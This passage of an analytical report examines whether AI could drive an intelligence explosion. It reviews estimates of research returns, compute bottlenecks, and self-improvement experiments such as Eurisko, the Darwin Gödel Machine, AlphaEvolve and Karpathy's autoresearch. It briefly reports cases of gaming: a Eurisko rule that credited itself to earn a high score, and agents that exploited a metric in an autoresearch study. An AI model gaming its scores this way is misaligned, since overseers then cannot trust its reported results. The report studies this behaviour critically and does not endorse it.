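| SAT solvers (which test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 1.28 to 6.90 | 0.91 to 0.70 times |
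| Linear programming (which finds the best plan under fixed limits) | 0.25 to 3.10 | 3.6 to 0.75 times |

Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. The data for the other three are compatible with either a loop that fades or one that speeds up. Even for chess, where Erdil and colleagues found a statistically significant link between research input and progress, they call the evidence weak because they could not correct for the effect of progress on research input. For example, a project that is going well may attract more contributors.

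### Why *r* falls on both sides of 1

The quickest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, as in the chip example. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses this method to get its value of 1. The division is exact only when the rate of progress is steady. The result is too high if progress is slowing down and too low if it is speeding up. Erdil and colleagues think the method probably overstates the returns in computer chess by a substantial amount.

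Research input is also hard to measure. Eth and Davidson, in their report for the research organisation Forethought, used the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for it. But AI researchers also use compute for experiments, and the supply of compute has been growing quickly. Counting only the researchers attributes to them progress that came from the extra experiments.

Cunningham and his co-authors therefore count staff, experiments and the compute used to run AI assistants, and weight each by its share of spending. They cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on staff, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on experiments, which grow 3.3-fold. Its research input then triples each year. If efficiency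 also triples, *r* is 1, but counting only staff would give 1.2.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real shares, and the published headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Outsiders know nothing about spending on AI assistants, which may now matter a good deal. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If such work made up even 5% of research spending, a company's research input would have grown 2.1-fold in that time instead of 1.7-fold. If efficiency kept rising at the old rate, *r* would fall from 1 to about 0.73.

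Efficiency is just as uncertain, because researchers usually calculate it as the part of a model's improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. The most quoted figure, now dated, comes from a 2024 Epoch AI paper, which found that the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists later estimates that cover the whole of model development. One from 2025 gives an efficiency gain of 3.5-fold a year, and another from February 2026 gives tenfold. The newest figures are the least secure because outsiders' estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are uncertain.

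Hans Gundlach and colleagues reached the opposite result in 2025. They estimated progress in pretraining at 2.5-fold a year for frontier models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. The next table shows each of these growth rates divided by two possible rates for research input.

| Yearly rise in efficiency | *r* if research input doubles each year | *r* if it triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
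| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier scale) | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, 2024 estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all development) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all development) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

These values differ ninefold, but the people who hold them may agree about whether ideas get harder to find and only be measuring different things. The right-hand column seems the better guide for recent years, since research input, including compute, has probably grown at least threefold. Even in that column, *r* could be anywhere from well below 1 to about 2.

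All these figures also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so applying them to machines assumes that research by machines has the same returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows one way the returns could differ. In its model, better technology lets a given amount of compute do more research and also shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. An estimate of how many more copies of an AI system a company can run would miss the second effect.

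### Gains that need large models

Over seven years, Gundlach's two rates, 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold a year, compound to about 17-fold and 610-fold. If most of the historical gains depended on ever larger training runs, a company that stopped adding chips would lose many of those gains, and the *r* for a software loop would be nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

As the last section described, Cunningham and his co-authors replied that companies may have pursued large-scale methods because they expected to have more chips. In support of this, they report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so small models have evidently improved fast on at least one target that people cared about. That is only one target, however, and Gundlach's result is still a good reason to distrust any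 forecast that applies the frontier rate to a company with a fixed stock of chips.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Even a high *r* would not speed up progress much if automated researchers had to wait for compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for compute. In their model, an elasticity of substitution below 1 rules out an explosion from software alone unless ideas become easier to find as efficiency rises. They consider that exception implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

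Their method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy a lot more compute per researcher, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher rises sixfold at an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, doubles at 1, and stays the same at 0.

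Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from rental rates for the chips each company probably used. Over the period, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. That pattern led to the estimate of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other.

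Then they counted experiments instead of units of compute. If a company can learn what it needs only from experiments close to the size of its largest model, the relevant quantity is the number of those it can afford. The largest models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay, even though each calculation became cheaper. Labour's share of spending still fell, as you would expect if companies couldn't replace the experiments with more researchers. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

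The gain from automated researchers depends heavily on how easily labour can substitute for compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a person. If labour and compute count equally and compute stays fixed, 50 times the labour multiplies research input by about 19 at an elasticity of 2.58, nearly doubles it at 0.5, and adds nothing at 0.

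There are reasons to distrust both estimates. If the simple version were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed its answer, but the answer changed completely. The version with near-frontier experiments has a worse problem, which comes from how Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute. They had no yearly figures, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so the data can't show how companies trade researchers against experiments, which is what the estimate is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

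The assumption that experiments use a third as much compute as training may also be far too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

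Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, with DeepMind alone and with other ways of measuring costs, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. In one check, calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which by their own criterion changes the conclusion from "an explosion is possible" to "compute will stop it". The practical difference is smaller than that suggests, because at 0.89, with labour and compute counting equally, unlimited labour could still multiply research input more than 300-fold before reaching the limit set by compute. But the change does show how little the data constrain the answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls these findings inconclusive, which seems right.

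The underlying disagreement is about how much a company can learn from small experiments. Sceptics point out that someone eventually has to run an expensive test, since a method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. Gundlach's finding supports the sceptics. The other side answers that good researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose better ideas and design more informative tests on small models. In Whitfill and Wu's illustration, a company that could afford one full-scale experiment could instead run 1,000 at a thousandth of the size, if it could extrapolate from the results.

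A fixed ability to extrapolate from small runs doesn't remove the bottleneck, because it raises the number of useful experiments only once. AI would have to extrapolate better than people do, and keep improving. If it could learn as much from runs a ten-thousandth of full size, the same chips would supply ten times as many experiments again. A company could check for this by having its models predict the results of large runs from small ones.

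Experiments could also measure the elasticity. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Since that would be expensive, they propose a cheaper alternative in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the rival theories predict similar results for a doubling. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise research input by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 47% at 2.58, a difference few managers could detect. It would be much better to ask about ten times the researchers, which would raise research input 1.8-fold at the lower elasticity and 4.6-fold at the higher.

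### Data, chips and electricity

AI systems also need data to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, works well in mathematics and coding because checking an answer there is easier than finding one. A model can generate many problems and keep only those whose solutions pass the check. Other subjects have no such check, so AI will probably need new methods to learn from far fewer examples.

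Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that progress would slow once models pass the best human work, because they would then have to produce better data than any that exists. But it argues that this would lengthen every later step by about the same proportion, so steps that were getting shorter would keep getting shorter. The arithmetic is correct. In the worked case with β at 0.3, making every doubling 50% longer would stretch the whole series from 64 months to 96, and progress would still speed up. But the argument assumes that the slowdown stays constant. If the factor by which data lengthens each doubling grew by about 23% every time, it would cancel the acceleration, and nobody has measured whether it grows.

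Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from improvements in data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes one writer who thinks most of it did, and an Epoch AI paper which argues that better algorithms mostly let models get more out of the data they have. Companies seem able to gain only once from filtering the text used in pretraining. The practice tasks used in later training may be easier to expand, partly because AI could help design them.

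A software loop, by definition, needs no additional chips or electricity. Hardware matters to it mainly because experiments require compute. If labour can't replace compute, automated research can go only about as fast as companies can install new machines. The supply of compute has been doubling roughly every seven months, but that growth depends on money, power and permission to build. Spending on AI cannot grow faster than the whole economy for very long. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

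A shortage of chips might not be permanent either, because the two chip loops that Davidson and colleagues describe could still speed up progress if the software loop stalled. They think effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

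In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam claimed in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He based this on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but that paper's own rough calculation is much less pessimistic. It puts the loop's strength at about 0.6, where 1 is the threshold, so the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

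If Naam's threshold is also 1, his claim implies a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. In the model, with *r* at 1, each additional ECI point would then raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, compared with the economists' 9%. Over the 16 points in their calculation, the total gain would be 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold. That is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but it overlaps with the 1.4- to twofold gains that technical workers reported in a METR survey earlier in 2026. So whether the loop seems "nearly there" or "nowhere near" depends largely on how far you believe people's reports about their own productivity. A higher *r* would shrink the gap to the threshold in either case. At 2.1, Naam's loop would need to be about two to five times stronger.

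Naam also argues, in Noahpinion's summary, that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute, and that progress shows no sign of accelerating. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

Arguments from the shape of a curve depend on its axes. ECI scores have risen in nearly a straight line with the *logarithm* of training compute, so a steady climb in the score requires compute and efficiency together to keep multiplying. The same scores show steady progress when plotted against time and diminishing returns when plotted against research spending. Neither slope measures the strength of the loop, which does not depend on the scale, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, provided that you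 use one scale throughout. If Epoch AI doubled the number of points for every improvement, each point would add half as much to research effort, but each gain in efficiency would yield twice as many points, leaving the strength of the loop unchanged.

The evidence published since Naam wrote bears most directly on his claim that there is no acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was around twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. A feedback loop that can't sustain itself can still produce a speedup like this. At a strength of 0.5, an improvement that comes from new staff or chips leads to a further improvement half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the original. In general, a loop of strength *s* below 1 multiplies progress by 1/(1 − *s*).

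A loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would therefore make progress only 11% to 25% faster. If METR is right, progress at Anthropic would have risen to 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and it rose to twice the old rate with AI. AI would then have multiplied the rate by 1.67, which corresponds to a strength of 0.4, so the loop would have to be about 2.5 times as strong to sustain itself. This conversion is crude because the repeated gains take time to arrive, so an early measurement may understate the loop's strength.

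METR's figure may also be misleading, because it rests on data that Anthropic has not made public and on the company's own version of the index instead of the public one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, but critics described by Hyperdimensional reply that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists other possible explanations, such as a one-time jump or a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. Naam's range looks too pessimistic if most of the doubling is real and due to AI, but it could still be right if most of the doubling has another cause.

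The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since also estimated a model of the loop. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find. But it doesn't show that *r* is below 1, since ideas were also getting harder to find in chip design, where *r* was about 5.

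## Experiments with AI systems that do AI research

The estimates of *r* come from research done entirely or mostly by people. Experiments test more directly whether machines can do research. A researcher gives an AI system a research task, such as improving code that trains a model, and measures the result. People have run such experiments since the 1970s.

### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that looked for interesting concepts in mathematics. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute its power to its many heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing promising topics and rating what it found. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM seemed to bring superintelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, blamed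 the failure on AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics as it moved into new fields.

Eurisko, the successor, was supposed to fix this by also discovering heuristics, so that it could get better at discovery. Its best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction game whose players design fleets of warships. The writer George Johnson reports that Eurisko easily won the 1981 tournament using principles it had discovered, though with some help from Lenat. Lenat put his own share of the credit at about 60%.

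Lenat and Brown explain that AM's method was hard to extend because it relied on Lisp's closeness to mathematics. AM made small changes to short Lisp programs, and changing a program that defined one mathematical concept often produced another sensible concept. Heuristics had no such relation to Lisp, so the same kinds of change nearly always made a good heuristic useless. Lenat, rather than Eurisko, improved the results by designing a new language in which changes to heuristics made sense more often. Eurisko also produced rules that exploited its rating system. One rule earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of other valuable rules. In the mid-1980s Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

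Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) takes a much stricter approach. The machine starts with a formal description of its hardware, code and goal, and searches for a proof that some rewrite of the code would serve the goal better. The proof must also show that switching now is better than continuing to look for another rewrite. The machine then makes the change, which may affect any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

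The guarantee is strong, but almost no real change meets the condition. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes code. The tool might help or confuse the system, depending on the model's training and the task, and the only practical way to find out is to try it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Three well-known recent systems test changes to code instead of requiring proof that the changes will help. In each, a language model proposes changes, a program scores them, and the system builds on those that score well.

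| System | What changes | What scores the change | What people fix | Did gains level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's own tools and working methods | Share of programming problems solved | The language model, the problems, the rules for choosing which agents to modify | Not clearly, in 80 rounds |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | A program that the user supplies | A scoring program, usually also from the user | The goal, the scoring program, the language models | Unclear, since the announcement gives single gains and no series |
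| Autoresearch (2026) | One file of code that trains a small model | How well the small model predicts unseen text | The data, the score, the time limit, the instructions | The second round gained somewhat less than the first |

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which is a language model together with the code that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round goes as follows:

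1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and archives it if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were fairly ordinary, such as adding a tool that edits part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

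The most informative comparison is with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved early on, but its gains soon tapered off. When the improved agents made the changes, progress continued for longer. This is direct evidence of small-scale recursion, since better agents made better modifications, but it doesn't show acceleration. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

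The system learned to get more out of a fixed language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run. Some of what it learned also helped in other settings. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent's code with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19% for the original code using the same model. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20%.

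Small tests can also overstate how good the best agent is. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. About a third of the apparent gain disappeared, probably because an agent that scores highest among many on a few problems is partly lucky.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding problems will also be better at modifying itself. Later systems try to relax this assumption. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two others, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, which comes closer to Schmidhuber's original idea.

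### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, has had the clearest practical effect on the training of a leading model. The user describes a problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator to score solutions. Google's Gemini models then write altered versions of the better programs found so far. The evaluator runs and scores each version, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which ones to build on next.

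Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used to train Gemini. This made the multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it had helped to train a successor to the models it uses.

Those two percentages imply that the routine took up only about 5% of training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5% shorter. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by 1% in a little over three days. A 1% saving is still valuable at Google's scale, and AlphaEvolve found it in days, whereas experts would have needed weeks. But shorter training does not make the next Gemini any better at proposing improvements. For the loop to continue, Google would have to use the saved computing time to train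 a better model or run more experiments.

AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

People still do a good deal of the work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a later paper on AlphaEvolve, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, and Google DeepMind says its team could set up most of the mathematical problems in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts are plausible, because counting how many spheres fit around another sphere is much easier than writing down everything a scientist wants from an experiment.

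### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. An AI coding agent edits a single file of about 630 lines that trains a small language model. After each edit, the model trains for five minutes, and a fixed test measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the score improves, discards it otherwise, and then tries another.

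*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Together, they cut a larger model's training time by 11%. *Auto-research* (adlrocha) describes one session of ten and a half hours that improved the test score by 2.82%. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. The agent also found an omission in how some of the model's parameters were treated, which skilled people had missed for months.

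The 11% is the drop in the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* gives 1.65 hours for a later entry, a further cut of 8%. Together, the two rounds made training about 22% faster. This measure has improved roughly 2.5-fold a year on average since 2019. At that pace, the 22% gain would have taken about eleven weeks, but it took less than a month.

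That comparison probably makes the agent look better than it was. Before the second round, Karpathy told it to look for ideas in a similar project, where people had already worked out several faster methods, so some of the gain came from adding known methods to his code. Two rounds are also too few to establish a trend, especially since Karpathy changed the instructions between them.

The results bear on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and its changes also helped a 24-layer model. But both models were tiny. The agent also tunes its changes to the chip it runs on, so adlrocha warns that they don't carry over to other machines.

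Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of automated search methods that AI laboratories had used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker than his agent, which could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. The more important limitation, which Kahn points out, is that the agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself. Making GPT-2 quicker to train does not make the agent better at research.

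### Whether the gains keep coming

A self-improvement loop can continue only if later rounds keep finding improvements, and the size of those gains depends heavily on the starting point. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents ran 1,197 trials on three training recipes, with no human help after the set-up, and improved them by 0.81%, 4.59% and 38.7%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the measures differ, but the spread suggests that some recipes had much more room for improvement than others.

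*AgentHPOBench* (2026) tested agents at tuning hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains, on 30 tasks. Several agents did better overall than conventional tuning methods, though not on every kind of task. Their later changes sometimes brought no improvement or undid earlier gains. The paper concludes that finding a good configuration and reliably refining it are distinct abilities.

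*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from their own experience. The researchers gave five agents series of related machine-learning tasks, usually with half an hour for each. They ran each agent both with its files and conversation history kept from task to task and with a fresh start every time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with experience led by 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with experience than without it.

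So experience gave the agents a head start but hardly improved their final results. This is modest evidence against a strong loop, in which each project should make the next one better as well as quicker. If any competent agent can reach the best possible score on a task in half an hour, experience can't raise that score. Qin and colleagues also ran most comparisons only once.

### Time horizons and Anthropic's training-code test

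METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI system can handle. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives a model the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's January 2026 figures, it was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

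METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* misleadingly describes this as how long the model "could work". The 16 hours are how long a skilled person would need for the task, and the model may finish much sooner.

METR can't give a firmer figure because it needs tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and it has too few very long tasks. If a set contained only six tasks longer than 16 hours, passing four of them instead of three would raise the success rate from 50% to 67%, and that one result could move the estimated horizon by many hours. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore can't show whether the leading models of 2026 improved faster than earlier ones, which is what someone looking for an intelligence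 explosion would want to know.

Anthropic has a test with no such limit on the score. Each time it releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. *The Research Loop*, an unsigned summary, says the rewritten code must still pass correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

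A 52-fold speedup is equivalent to nearly three fourfold speedups in a row. If each took a person as long as the first, reaching 52-fold would take 11 to 23 hours, and probably longer, since the easy savings usually come first. This is a large advance in less than a year on work that AI researchers do.

The size of a speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so Mythos Preview's 52-fold result doesn't mean it could make Anthropic's own training 52 times faster. AlphaEvolve did similar work on Gemini's training code, which experts had already optimised, and cut training time by 1%. Anthropic also designed the test and ran it on its own models, so an independent version on code from another source would be more convincing.

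### Do people work faster with AI?

A high score on a self-contained task doesn't show how much AI helps people with their usual work. METR measured this in a randomised trial in early 2025, with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The programmers had expected to save time, and afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

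The trial is weak evidence about current AI, because it used tools from February to June 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. Its finding about self-reports is still useful. People who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered them, which is a good reason to be careful with any survey of productivity gains.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI among people who had been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, objects that people were citing the 18% figure as proof of a boost of that size, which METR had not claimed.

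METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal. A randomised trial requires people to do some tasks without AI, and many programmers no longer wanted to. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use AI for.

This selection probably makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 tasks and makes no difference to another 50 of the same length. The true average saving is 25%. If programmers withhold 40 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment includes only 10 of those and all 50 of the others, and the measured saving falls to about 8%. METR (2026) thinks AI likely did speed programmers up by late 2025, and that the effect could be much larger among the people and tasks missing from the study. It is redesigning the study, but until someone finds a better design,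 the most rigorous method of measuring uplift will be least reliable for the people who rely most on AI.

### Research without an automatic score

In nearly all the experiments so far, a program could check the answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when it can't. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables is meant to handle.

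An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to specialised chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would. They gave one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The team intervened only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

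The failures were in judgement. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents gave them up after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then set out to argue that no good detector could exist, though it had 110 hours left. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half their budget for the model unspent.

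An AI reviewer that could see only the finished draft rejected it in all fifteen rounds, and its comments identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded to these warnings by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Several of the project's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. But the papers' main faults, such as tiny samples and conclusions that didn't follow from them, are objective. When the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, most of the same problems appeared. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model on the task, so a newer system might do better.

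The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to blind reviewers, which has produced more encouraging headlines. One of three papers from AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But reviewing at machine learning conferences is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. If a poor paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, someone who submits three has a 49% chance of getting at least one accepted.

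After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5, a newer model, to improve the software around their agents. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine succeeded at a similar job by testing each change on dozens of programming problems. Without a quick and reliable test of research quality, the same method can't determine which changes to keep.

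### How far automatic scoring can reach

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how well agents can do when their work can be scored. Their agents proposed training methods and data to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks measured each behaviour, and the agents also had to preserve the model's general ability. The best methods greatly reduced these behaviours and still worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

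Starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve the results, so Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That seems too broad, because people had already decided which failures mattered and built the benchmarks that measured them. Those decisions are a large part of the guidance a senior researcher gives. The paper's title is more accurate because it refers only to "well-characterized" failures.

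The experiments give strong evidence that AI systems can improve methods when someone has defined success in advance and a program can check it quickly. They give much weaker evidence about whether AI systems can choose problems, recognise dead ends or judge whether a result matters, and most of that evidence is discouraging. How much this limits an intelligence explosion is uncertain, because nobody has measured how much of AI development depends on each kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that steady improvement on well-defined goals might be enough to speed up progress a lot. None of these experiments lets an AI system train the full model that replaces it, so they can't show whether a cycle of AI systems training their successors would sustain itself.

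Automatic scores can also mislead, as Eurisko's self-crediting rule did. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applied Karpathy's method to matching recordings of Quran recitation with the text, using a score that agents could exploit. The best agent's program did about ten times better on unseen data than one that people had refined for months, and replaced it in a working application. But the paper's title distinguishes agents that generalise from those that merely maximise the metric, and in an unattended loop of hundreds of experiments, nobody checks which kind an agent is.

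The boundary could move if AI systems became reliable judges of research. Developers could then train models on those judgements, as they now train them on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment look promising, but they reviewed only bad papers, so they may reject everything. A cheap test would be to give them a mixture of strong and weak papers, all unpublished.

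## Records from inside AI companies

None of those experiments covered the development of a full-scale model from start to finish. AI companies keep records of this work, including how much of it their AI systems do, how quickly their models improve, and how many people and chips the companies use, but they publish only a small selection. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine many of its unpublished records. The resulting assessment is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up the development of AI, though outsiders cannot check most of it.

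### What the companies count

The best-known figures measure quite different things.

| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2024 | More than a quarter of new code | Code that AI generated and engineers then accepted |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% of merged code | Code written by Claude, among all the code that staff approved |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times as much code | Code that the typical engineer merges per day, compared with 2024 |
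| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% on its R&D Automation Index | Share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An "automated research intern" | A system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, where a skilled researcher would need a few days |

None of these is an acceleration factor. The share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether anyone is producing more. If AI wrote 80% of the code and the total stayed the same, engineers would type less and check more, and might save little time.

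Anthropic's eightfold figure measures the volume of code per engineer, which was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026. But Anthropic warns that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic's figures are unaudited and that the company issued them days after filing to go public.

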